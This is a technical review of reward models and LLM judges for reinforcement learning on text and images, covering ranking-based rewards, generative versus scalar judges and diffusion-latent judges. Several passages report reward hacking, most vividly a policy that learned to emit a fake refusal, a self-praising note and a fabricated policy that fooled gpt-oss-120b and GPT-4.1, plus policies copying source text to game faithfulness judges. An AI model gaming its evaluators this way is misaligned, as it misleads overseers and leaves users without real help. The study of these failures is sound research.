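RRC stands for ranking-based reward construction. It discards the probabilities and counts wins instead. The judge compares every pair of outputs $o_1,\dots,o_m$ in a group, and each output's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats:

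$$r_i=\alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}[o_i\succ o_j]$$

If four outputs win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12. The advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

The scaling factor $\alpha$, normally 0.1, cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, unless the policy also gets a separate reward. In the runs where the policy reasoned before answering, it also earned 1 for using the required format. Wang and colleagues found that training got worse when $\alpha$ exceeded 1, which they attribute to unstable normalisation. But normalisation removes any common scale, so at least in the runs with a format reward, it is more likely that the larger win rewards outweighed the format reward.

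Win counts hide how large the gaps between outputs are. The example below assumes that the true quality of each output is known.

| Output | True quality | Advantage from quality | Wins | Advantage from wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.0 | 0.61 | 3 | 1.34 |
| Second | 8.9 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Third | 8.8 | 0.54 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

The third output is almost as good as the first, but training on wins makes the model less likely to produce it. If the judge can't reliably distinguish the top three, their order will vary from prompt to prompt and some of this error will average out, but a judge that always detects the small difference will produce the same error every time.

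Wang and colleagues argue that win counts reflect margins, because a much better output beats more rivals. That holds for outputs far apart in a varied group, but neighbours in a consistent ranking always differ by exactly one win. To resolve cycles, the paper's method settles the most lopsided comparisons first, drops any verdict that would contradict them, and rewards each output by the number ranked below it. This also removes any information about margins that inconsistent verdicts might have carried. In a group of eight, the rewards are always 0.7, 0.6 and so on down to 0, whatever the outputs are like. Even so, resolving cycles this way raised AlpacaEval2 scores by 0.6 points with 3B judges and 1.9 with 8B ones.

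Majority voting loses margins in a similar way. When the judge compares a pair eight times, a 5–3 majority and a unanimous verdict both count as one win. Using the share of votes as the reward would keep the difference without further comparisons.

The second version of RRC compares each output with a set of anchors, responses that a fixed reference policy generated in advance. The reward is the number of anchors an output beats. If four outputs beat 7, 7, 6 and 1 of eight anchors, their advantages are 0.70, 0.70, 0.30 and −1.71, so the poor output scores far below the three good ones, which have similar advantages.

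Fixed anchors also keep the standard the same throughout training. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a reference response from the current policy gets harder to beat as the policy improves. But once every output beats all eight anchors, the rewards are equal and give GRPO no learning signal. Using more anchors helped in their tests, but 8 or 16 gave much of the benefit, and results with 256 levelled off or got slightly worse.

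### How much the win counts helped

The figures below are AlpacaEval2 scores, in per cent, for policies that reasoned before answering. The policy scored 27.4% before reinforcement learning.

| Source of the reward | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Generative, verdict probability | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Generative, verdict probability without a trace | 32.4 | 35.1 |
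| Generative, wins within the group | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Generative, wins against eight anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Generative, anchors with eight votes per comparison | 37.5 | 41.3 |

The paper's main reported gain is from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval2, with anchors adding 3.6 points and voting another 1.9. A language model scores this benchmark, so some of the gain could come from the policy learning to please judges in general. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, provides better evidence that the policy improved. Accuracy there rose from 41.2% to 48.6% with the same change, while the policy trained with the scalar reward model got 42.0%.

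Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. With a 3B judge and a matched number of judgements, the verdict-probability reward reached 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities. Averaging did worse than a single judgement, which reached 31.4%. This is odd because averaging over traces should reduce the collapse. The drop may just be variation between training runs. If so, differences of a point or two in the table mean little, but the gains from counting wins are larger than that.

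Two missing experiments would help explain those gains. The verdict-probability reward compares each output with a single reference, whereas win counts use seven or eight opponents. Averaging the probabilities over the same eight anchors would show whether counting wins matters or whether having more opponents is enough. The second experiment would rank the outputs by the scalar model's scores and use each output's rank as its reward. This takes almost no computation, and if it worked as well, the benefit would come from ranking rather than from generative judges.

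### Checking the cost

Comparing every pair of $m$ outputs takes $m(m-1)/2$ judgements. Wang and colleagues wrongly give this as $\mathcal{O}(m\log m)$, which would be right for a sorting method that skips most pairs. Comparing every output with $n$ anchors takes $mn$ judgements, so anchors save work only when $n$ is less than $(m-1)/2$, which Wang and colleagues call typical.

Comparing outputs with anchors took more judgements than comparing them with each other in the paper's main experiments, which used eight outputs and eight anchors. The anchor comparisons took 64 judgements per prompt and the comparisons within the group took 28, or 512 and 224 with voting. Eight anchors save judgements only when the group has 18 or more outputs.

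Training with anchors took 10.6 hours, compared with 13.2 for comparisons within the group, even though it didn't use fewer judgements. The verdict-probability reward took 10.5 hours and the scalar model 8.2. The paper doesn't explain why anchors were faster than comparisons within the group. The system may be able to compare an output with stored anchors as soon as that output is finished, whereas comparisons within a group have to wait for the slower outputs.

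Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also sampled eight outputs per prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware. Even their pointwise reasoning judges needed 32 GPUs, as many as the policy, for runs of about 120 hours.

These costs may be one reason why scalar models remain common. Wang and colleagues say that training a scalar reward model is still the typical way to supply rewards when a program can't check the answers. Reasoning models have also been used in more specialised training. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which researchers used them to judge outputs during safety training.

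### When the more accurate judge trains the weaker policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) directly tested whether judges that reason make better rewards in creative writing, where no program can check the result. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model in place of people.

They built this "gold" judge by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It gave a verdict without reasoning and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold judge then labelled about 22,000 other pairs, and they used these to train two versions of smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The answer-only version learned the verdict token with cross-entropy. The reasoning version wrote a reasoning trace before its verdict and trained with GRPO, with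 a reward for the right verdict.

For the 4B reasoning judge, they also compared ways of training the trace. The figures show how often it agreed with the gold judge.

| Training of the 4B reasoning judge | Agreement with gold |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| STaR | 60.7% |
| Imitating traces from Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

STaR added almost nothing, as in the experiments of Mahan and colleagues, and GRPO did far better than imitation. The GRPO reward included a bonus for picking the right story in both orders. The bonus had practically no effect because it multiplied the reward of every correct trace in a group by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation cancelled out.

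The reasoning judges agreed with gold more often than the answer-only judges at every size. The researchers then used both kinds to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy trained on the preferred one unless the verdicts cancelled out. Online DPO uses the verdict directly, so it doesn't need the conversion to a numerical reward that caused problems with RRC's judges.

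Raychev and colleagues measured the policies in Elo points, a rating scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a comparison. The gold judge made the comparisons. The table gives the answer-only policy's lead at each run's highest point.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
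| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate kind of judge trained the stronger policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the lead was entirely above zero. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to a 67% chance of winning. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies.

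In a separate run with 4B models, the policy clearly overoptimized. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By the end, it no longer consistently outperformed a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge.

Even within a single judge's training, a more accurate checkpoint did not always train a better policy. The researchers saved the 4B reasoning judge every 50 steps as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The checkpoint from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the final checkpoint did.

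A judge's size predicted the policy's peak rating better than whether the judge reasoned or answered directly. With a 4B policy, answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters produced peak ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719, so using a judge larger than the policy still helped. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B one.

### Why errors can matter more than their number

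The DPO loss helps to explain how a more accurate judge can do more harm. Let $\Delta$ be how much more strongly the policy favours the better story than its frozen copy does, measured in log-probability. The loss is $\ell_+=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge labels the pair correctly and $\ell_-=-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it gets the pair wrong. The two gradients differ by

$$\nabla\ell_- - \nabla\ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

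The damage from a wrong label therefore varies in size and direction from pair to pair. If a judge makes errors at random, much of the damage cancels out over thousands of pairs. If another judge makes half as many errors but always in favour of stories that end with a moral, the policy learns to end its stories with morals. Static accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong but not whether its errors point the same way. Raychev and colleagues didn't have the data to check whether this happened in their runs.

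They suggest another possible cause is that a judge rewarded only for its verdict learned arguments that work on its training stories but fail on stories the policy writes. This is plausible because many correct verdicts in HelpSteer3 rest on weak reasoning.

The headline result is tentative. The gold judge is itself a Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning, so the answer-only judges may share its errors. The two kinds of judge differed in training objective as well as format, so the reasoning trace may not have caused the difference in results. Each setting had only one training run, and the intervals in the table don't cover variation between runs.

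A check with a second judge, Qwen3-235B, was inconclusive. It compared stories from the policies' peaks and chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases (17 of 40 for policies trained with 4B judges and 25 of 40 for those trained with 14B judges). High ratings from the gold judge also don't guarantee good writing. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line.

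### A reasoning gold judge gives the opposite result

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on general requests and found reasoning judges far better. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which reasoned at length and scored each response from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges on its scores, then used those judges to train policies with GRPO. To avoid frequent ties, they set the reward to the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

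The non-reasoning judges learned only the gold judge's scores, while the reasoning judges first learned to imitate its reasoning traces and then trained with GRPO. All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended in severe reward hacking, with near-perfect scores from their own judge but falling scores from the gold judge. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving, as measured by the gold judge.

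The judge with higher static agreement with the gold standard was again the worse one for training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9, but the 4B judge trained the policy that rated higher under the gold standard.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs. When prompted for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge generated a refusal that cited a platform policy against writing text. It then printed a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and a fabricated policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. All of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected followed this pattern. The gold judge kept accepting them even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against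 the trick.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from another developer. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, this 8-billion-parameter policy won 89.6% of the time, more than Gemini 2.5 and slightly less than OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). A policy that is useless to its users can therefore score well on a benchmark that uses this kind of judge.

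The researchers also added criteria written by the gold judge to the prompt of a 14B judge that did not use reasoning. This raised its agreement to 89.7, but policies trained with it still hacked the reward. Among 8B judges that did reason, the gold judge gave higher ratings to policies trained with one whose reasoning traces averaged 982 tokens than to those trained with judges that averaged 200 or 43.

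The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. In both, the better reward came from judges that worked the same way as the gold judge, giving only an answer if it did and reasoning first if it did. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without using the gold judge's reasoning traces. Policies trained against these judges hacked the reward, just as policies trained against non-reasoning judges did. The reasoning judges that did poorly for Raychev and colleagues had the same kind of training. This evidence suggests that a judge doesn't become a better reward by learning to reason only from whether its verdicts are right or wrong. Policies trained against judges that imitate the gold judge's traces do get higher scores from the gold judge, but partly because they learn to produce outputs that fool it. Human ratings of the finished policies would be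 a much better test than a third gold judge.

### Wrong answers that judges accept

Mathematics problems don't require a gold judge, because a program can check the final answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school problems, with prompted off-the-shelf models as judges providing the reward. The judges saw the problem and the solution and answered "Yes" or "No" without writing a trace. The reward was a probability computed from the difference between the logits for the two answers, which avoided the collapse that follows a trace.

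The results below are for the policy with half a billion parameters. Judge quality is the chance, at the start of training, that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above an incorrect one.

| Judge | Judge quality | Solutions accepted, start to end | Correct answers, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% |
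| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% to 88% | 33% to 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |

The judges accepted more and more solutions while the policy got no better at mathematics, or got much worse. Better judges tended to accept a smaller share of wrong answers late in training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of policy and judge. Even with the strongest judge, accuracy only stayed level.

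Wang tested whether the training recipe could work by replacing the judge with the correct answers. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judges. The smaller policy showed no clear improvement even with the correct answers, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges, although its steep declines under weak judges can.

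The accepted errors are easy to overlook. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave the solution a reward of 0.82. A judge that wrote out the sum might have caught the mistake, but these experiments didn't test reasoning judges.

A policy can also learn to exploit a judge that is a copy of itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the same 12-billion-parameter Gemma model served as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points after training, with no significant change in the share that were correct. The judge accepted 54% of wrong answers before training and 75% to 82% afterward. The other two runs didn't show this inflation, so a single run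 without it would have been poor evidence that the method was safe.

### Gaming the criteria

A policy can learn to game a judge without training against it. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using documents found by a search system. Judges for this task often have no correct answer for comparison and check whether the model's answer is faithful to the documents. Nagori trained models with GRPO and a related method, using as proxies for the judges' criteria measures of word overlap that take little compute.

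The models learned to copy passages from the documents. A copied passage is perfectly faithful to its source, so a faithfulness judge would rate it highly even if it doesn't answer the question. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the trained models gave the correct answer 21% of the time, compared with 51% for the original model. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). Models remained accurate when they stated their answer before the copied text.

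Adding a format penalty, a common precaution, raised the rate of verbatim copying to 99%, compared with 27% when Nagori only cleaned the outputs. The judge's average score was also misleading because it excluded unscored answers, including many that a developer most needs to see. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used measure, returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from the models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original model's answers to the same questions.

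The results show a weakness in the judge's criteria, but not how quickly a policy would learn to exploit it with the judge as the reward, because these models were trained on word overlap. A longer reasoning trace won't fix the weakness if the criteria cover faithfulness but not whether the question was answered.

Prompted judges can prefer model-written text even before any training against them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compared expert-written sections of academic papers with versions by GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Pairwise judges preferred the models' versions between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the writer and the judge. If the experts' sections are better, as the researchers assume, using such a judge as a reward would train the policy in the wrong direction. The researchers kept the judge but adjusted its written criteria until it favoured the good human sections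 in a training set. With the new criteria, it also ranked human writing higher on papers outside that set.

Another approach is to retrain the judge as the policy changes. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) does this for medical research grant abstracts, training a judge to tell the policy's abstracts from real ones. The training data includes abstracts from earlier in the run so that the judge can still detect old exploits as it learns to detect new ones. The reward comes from a running average of the judge's weights, which keeps the scores from jumping after each update. The researchers measured how often the policy's abstracts fooled five separate language-model judges and human experts. Outside judges matter because success against the policy's own judge could be another case of reward hacking.

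## Judging generated images

Many of the early reward models for generated images were scalar models built on CLIP, whose two encoders turn pictures and captions into vectors. PickScore and HPSv2, both from 2023, start from CLIP's pretrained weights and learn from people's choices between images of the same prompt. With $f$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, up to a constant factor:

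$$r(x,y)=\frac{f(y)\cdot g(x)}{\lVert f(y)\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert}$$

The image encoder turns the picture into a vector without using the prompt, so it can't prioritise the details that matter for that prompt. If the prompt asks for a red cube on a blue sphere, the vector may record both colours and both shapes but not which colour belongs to which shape. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang et al., 2026) describes CLIP similarity as unreliable for prompts that combine elements in this way.

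*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that processes the image and prompt together, and added a small scoring network on top. Its 1.17 million comparisons cover 16 generators and real photographs, whereas earlier reward models had learned mostly from the output of Stable Diffusion and its variants. Between 9 and 19 people judged each newly annotated pair.

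HPSv3 is still a scalar model, but it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each score. The probability of a preference is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\iint \sigma(r_1-r_2)\,\mathcal N(r_1\mid\mu_1,s_1)\,\mathcal N(r_2\mid\mu_2,s_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2$$

If two images' mean scores differ by 2, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives the higher-scoring image an 88% chance of being preferred. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, the chance drops to about 82%. A mislabelled pair then adds 1.70 to the loss instead of 2.13, so annotators' mistakes affect training less.

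Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, tested these models on four sets of human preferences. PickScore averaged 69.5%, HPSv2 70.1% and HPSv3 74.8%. One of the four sets comes from HPSv3's own dataset, and without it HPSv3's lead over HPSv2 shrinks from 4.7 points to 2.5.

### The probability that one picture beats another

RewardDance, ByteDance's family of verdict-token judges, appeared a month after HPSv3, in September 2025. Its main version reads the prompt $x$, a reference image $y_{\text{ref}}$, a new image $y$ and an instruction $c$. The instruction lists criteria such as object consistency and text accuracy, then asks whether the second image is better than the first. The reward is

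$$r=p_\theta(\text{yes}\mid x,\,y_{\text{ref}},\,y,\,c)$$

Before training begins, the system generates up to 16 candidate images for each prompt. The judge compares them in pairs, and the winners become the references to beat.

Wu and colleagues used explanations from a stronger ByteDance model in training. One concerns the prompt "Inflatable cap in the shape of fruit". The second picture shows an inflatable watermelon that covers the wearer's face, and the reason given for rejecting it is that it isn't a cap.

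The pointwise variant is quicker because it has no reference to process. Wu and colleagues use it for search during generation. The system starts several images from different random noise, and at intervals the judge discards the least promising ones.

### Sending gradients through the judge

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Most such models work on a latent, a compressed version of the picture that a decoder turns into pixels at the end. All of these quantities are continuous, so a developer can calculate how a small change in the generator's weights $\theta$ would change the picture, and how that change would affect the reward. Reward feedback learning (ReFL), the method used to train with RewardDance, does this by the chain rule:

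$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial r}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial\theta}$$

The first factor gives a direction of improvement for every pixel, which is far more information than one number per picture. But the judge has to be differentiable. A scalar score and the probability of "yes" are both differentiable because they are smooth functions of the pixels.

When a judge samples a reasoning trace before its verdict, gradients can't pass through the trace to the image's pixels. If the judge writes "the hand has five fingers", a slight change to one pixel will almost always leave the sentence unchanged, and at some point it will abruptly become "six fingers", so there is no useful slope to follow. A developer could hold the trace fixed and differentiate only the verdict probability after it, but this ignores the image's effect on the trace. By then, the probability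 is also usually close to 0 or 1, where its slope is small. The slope with respect to the log-odds is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

Wu and colleagues put RewardDance's verdict before its explanation to save time, but ReFL would have left them little choice.

GRPO-type methods avoid the problem because they need only the reward's value, so the judge can write text of any length. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 version for image generators, adds randomness to each denoising step, which gives each step a probability. Training can then raise or lower that probability according to how the finished image compares with others in its group. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) trains image and video generators this way, using a pairwise judge that picks new criteria for each prompt.

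The slope $p(1-p)$ may also explain why RewardDance works better with good references. The trained generator scored 83.6 out of 100 for how well its pictures matched their prompts when the references were the two best of 16 candidates, and 80.6 when they were the two worst. If nearly every new picture beats a poor reference, $p$ stays close to 1 and the gradient almost vanishes. Using the log-odds as the reward would remove this effect, but Wu and colleagues don't report trying it.

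### What each change in RewardDance added

Wu and colleagues trained two generators, the open model FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. Human evaluators then checked whether the pictures contained the key elements of 240 prompts. All the judges in this table have 8 billion parameters.

| Judge used in training | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Scalar, one image | 70.8 | 80.7 |
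| Verdict token, one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Verdict token, with a reference image | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| Verdict token, reference and training on explanations | – | 83.6 |

Replacing the scalar layer with a verdict token added 0.8 points on FLUX and 0.3 on Seedream. If all 240 prompts count equally, 0.3 points is less than the gain from getting one more prompt completely right. Even that gain may not come from the token, because the pointwise variant also adds an instruction to the prompt and a small cross-entropy term to the loss. A small gain is expected, since a verdict token without reasoning is algebraically a scalar layer with better starting weights.

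The reference image added 1.4 and 0.6 points. Training on explanations added 2.0 points on Seedream, more than the verdict token and the reference combined, even though the judge wrote no explanation before scoring. The teacher's explanations probably taught it which details to check. The method doesn't limit this benefit to verdict tokens, since a scalar model could also learn to write explanations during training and then score without them. The plain scalar judge accounts for 6.6 points of the 9.5-point total gain on Seedream.

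Size had a larger effect. The next table gives results for RewardDance judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters.

| Measure | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static accuracy, in-distribution (%) | 64.7 | 69.4 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| Static accuracy, out-of-distribution (%) | 69.1 | 69.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 80.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev after training | 70.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Seedream 3.0 after training | 74.9 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
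| Seedream 3.0 with search, no training | 75.1 | 76.3 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Text-to-video preference | +28% | +32% | +41% | +45% | +49% |
| Image-to-video preference | +29% | +34% | +37% | +41% | +47% |

Increasing the judge's size from 1 to 26 billion parameters raised Seedream's score by 9.9 points but FLUX's by only 2.9. Training with the 8B scalar judge gave better results on Seedream than training with the 4B verdict-token judge, but on FLUX even a 2B verdict-token judge did better than the 8B scalar one. Going from an 8B to a 26B judge added 3.2 points for the full Seedream model and 1.8 for a smaller version. Larger judges seem to help most when the generator is strong enough to learn from finer distinctions.

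Wu and colleagues credit the generative design with making this scaling possible. Testing that would require scalar judges at several sizes, but the only one with a reported alignment score has 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues showed that scalar models also improve with size on text.

In-distribution accuracy predicted the results poorly. The 4B judge was four points less accurate than the 2B judge, but the Seedream model trained with it scored 4.2 points higher. Wu and colleagues recommend out-of-distribution accuracy instead, though the 4B and 8B judges tied on that measure and the generators trained with them still differed.

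For the video figures, people compared ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 after reinforcement learning with the same model before it. The score is the share of videos they found better after training minus the share they found worse, so +49% could mean 60% better, 11% worse and 29% the same. On a separate 0-to-2 scale for matching the text, Seedance scored 1.66, just ahead of Google's Veo 3.0 at 1.63. When the videos started from a given image, it tied with Kling 2.1 at 1.65. None of the video experiments included a scalar judge, so they provide evidence about size but not about verdict tokens.

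### Reward variance and reward hacking

Wu and colleagues also claim to have resolved reward hacking, citing the variance of the reward late in training. The variance fell as training went on with a 2B scalar judge or the smaller verdict-token judges, but rewards stayed spread out with the 26B judge. The researchers interpret falling variance as a sign that the generator has collapsed into producing uniform pictures that score highly.

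However, the variance of the reward depends on how high the scores are as well as on how varied the pictures are. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" for two pictures differ by 2. If the log-odds are −1 and 1, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, but if they are 3 and 5, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99. As a generator improves, the spread of probabilities can therefore shrink by a factor of ten while the pictures stay as varied as before. A stricter judge will produce more variance for the same reason.

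The variances of the two kinds of judge can't be compared directly, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1 while a scalar score has no fixed range. High variance also doesn't rule out reward hacking. A trick that works on half the prompts would produce a wide spread of rewards, as would a judge whose scores were mostly noise.

The human ratings are better evidence. People rated pictures from generators trained with larger judges as matching their prompts better, so the higher rewards reflected at least some real improvement. But ByteDance ran the evaluation itself, and the ratings cover only one quality at one point in training. They wouldn't reveal a decline after an earlier peak, or a generator that had learned to draw every requested object in the same dull style. Human ratings at several checkpoints and a direct measure of how much pictures of the same prompt differ would test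 the claim properly.

In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead interpret higher variance in a judge's scores as a stronger learning signal. They trained two 7B judges of edited images on the same examples, one with scores from GPT-4.1 and the other with scores from GPT-5. The two were almost equally accurate (63.7% and 63.8%), but the judge trained on GPT-4.1's scores varied more in its own scoring, with a standard deviation of 2.87 against 2.53. The image editor trained with that judge also did slightly better, scoring 6.38 against 6.29 out of 10 when GPT-4.1 graded the results and 5.83 against 5.77 when GPT-5 did.

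The difference is small enough to be ordinary variation between runs. The explanation is also incomplete, because Flow-GRPO's normalisation cancels any overall stretching of the scores. A wider spread could still help if it reduced ties or increased the real differences between pictures relative to the noise.

### Judging with the diffusion model itself

A vision-language judge works on pixels, so ReFL has to decode every latent and send gradients back through both the judge and the decoder. Liu, Yang and colleagues avoid this with DiNa-LRM, a scalar reward model that scores the latent directly. It is built from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion model with about 2 billion parameters. A small network combines features from several of the diffusion model's layers into one number.

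Diffusion models learn from noisy inputs, so DiNa-LRM does too. During training, it mixes each latent with noise in a proportion $t$ between 0 (clean) and 1 (pure noise). Noise hides differences between pictures, and the loss allows for this. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of the human choice is

$$P(y_c\succ y_r)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_c-r_r}{\sqrt{2\,(2t^2+0.01)}}\right)$$

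A score difference of 0.5 means the higher-scoring image is almost certain to be preferred on clean latents, but the probability falls to 73% at $t=0.4$ and 64% at $t=0.7$. Training on clean latents alone gave an average accuracy of 64.9% on the four test sets, while training across all noise levels gave 71.5%. The judge was most accurate when scoring moderately noisy latents, perhaps because a little noise removes distracting detail.

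Combining features from three noise levels raised the average to 72.5%, which is 2.3 points below HPSv3. UnifiedReward, a generative judge of several kinds of output, scored 72.8%, and its reasoning version scored 69.6%.

These averages overstate how well DiNa-LRM predicts unfamiliar preferences, because it was trained on HPSv3's dataset and one of the four test sets comes from that dataset. On the other three sets it averages 71.7%, about the same as HPSv2, an older CLIP model that averages 71.9%.

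The savings in memory and computation are much clearer. For one ReFL update at a resolution of 1,024 by 1,024, DiNa-LRM used 51% less peak memory than HPSv3 and 71% less computation for the reward. Some of the savings come from DiNa-LRM being smaller than HPSv3, which has about 7 billion parameters. Over 150 training steps, the generator's PickScore rating also rose faster with DiNa-LRM than with HPSv3. PickScore was not part of the reward, but it is a fairly weak measure of improvement.

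Longer training led to reward hacking, in which the generator inserted objects nobody had asked for or drifted in style. Liu and colleagues also warn that a judge of latents may miss flaws that appear only in the pixels. Each DiNa-LRM judge works in only one latent space, so a generator with a different encoder needs a new judge.

Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, use even smaller latent judges, each for a single attribute such as an oil-painting style. They limit hacking by bounding the reward. If $R$ is the judge's score, $T$ a target taken from real examples and $\eta$ a constant that sets how gradual the limit is, the reward is

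$$B=-\eta\log\!\left(1+e^{(T-R)/\eta}\right)$$

With $T=4$ and $\eta=1$, the formula's slope is 0.88 at a score of 2, 0.5 at 4 and 0.12 at 6, so pushing the style beyond the target brings little benefit. When $\eta$ is 1, the formula equals $\log\sigma(R-T)$, the log-probability of beating a reference that scores $T$. A scalar judge can therefore have the same built-in limit as RewardDance's comparison with a reference image. GRPO's normalisation would undo this limit, so Weng and colleagues divide by a scale shared across groups instead of each group's own standard deviation.

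### Two judges of image editing

An image-editing model receives a picture and an instruction, such as "make the car red". The judge has to check that the car is red and that nothing else changed. Two judges from September 2025 take opposite approaches.

EditScore is a generative reward model for image edits. It gives each edit two scores from 0 to 25, writing an analysis before each. One score measures how well the edit follows the instruction and preserves the rest of the picture, and the other measures visual quality. The final score is their geometric mean, so scores of 25 and 4 give 10, where an ordinary average would give 14.5. Luo and colleagues trained EditScore on scores and reasons from GPT-4.1.

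*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a scalar model with separate outputs for instruction following and visual quality. It was trained with HPSv3's loss on more than 200,000 human preference pairs. Trained to rank pairs, the model reached 64.0% on the editing part of GenAI-Bench, a test of human preferences. The same base model trained to predict people's absolute scores reached 49.6%. GPT-5 as a prompted judge scored 59.6%, and random guessing scores 26% because the test includes ties.

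EditReward scores an image in about a quarter of a second, which makes it practical for filtering data. Its developers used it to score 46,000 training examples and fine-tuned an editor on the best 20,000. On GEdit-Bench, where GPT-4o graded the edits, that editor scored 7.09 out of 10, compared with 6.78 for one trained on the full set. Filtering needs scores that can be compared across prompts. *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026) therefore considers pairwise judges unsuitable for filtering and uses a generative judge that scores one edit at a time.

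Writing reasons before scoring raised the accuracy of EditScore's 7B model on its developers' benchmark from 62.1% to 65.9%, and averaging four judgements raised it to 72.7%. Much of the gain from averaging may come from breaking ties, as with IRPM on text. The benchmark counts a pair as correct only if the better edit gets a strictly higher score, so ties count as errors. This explains how the untrained base model could score 43%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Widening the scoring scale from 0–10 to 0–25 also helped, probably for the same reason.

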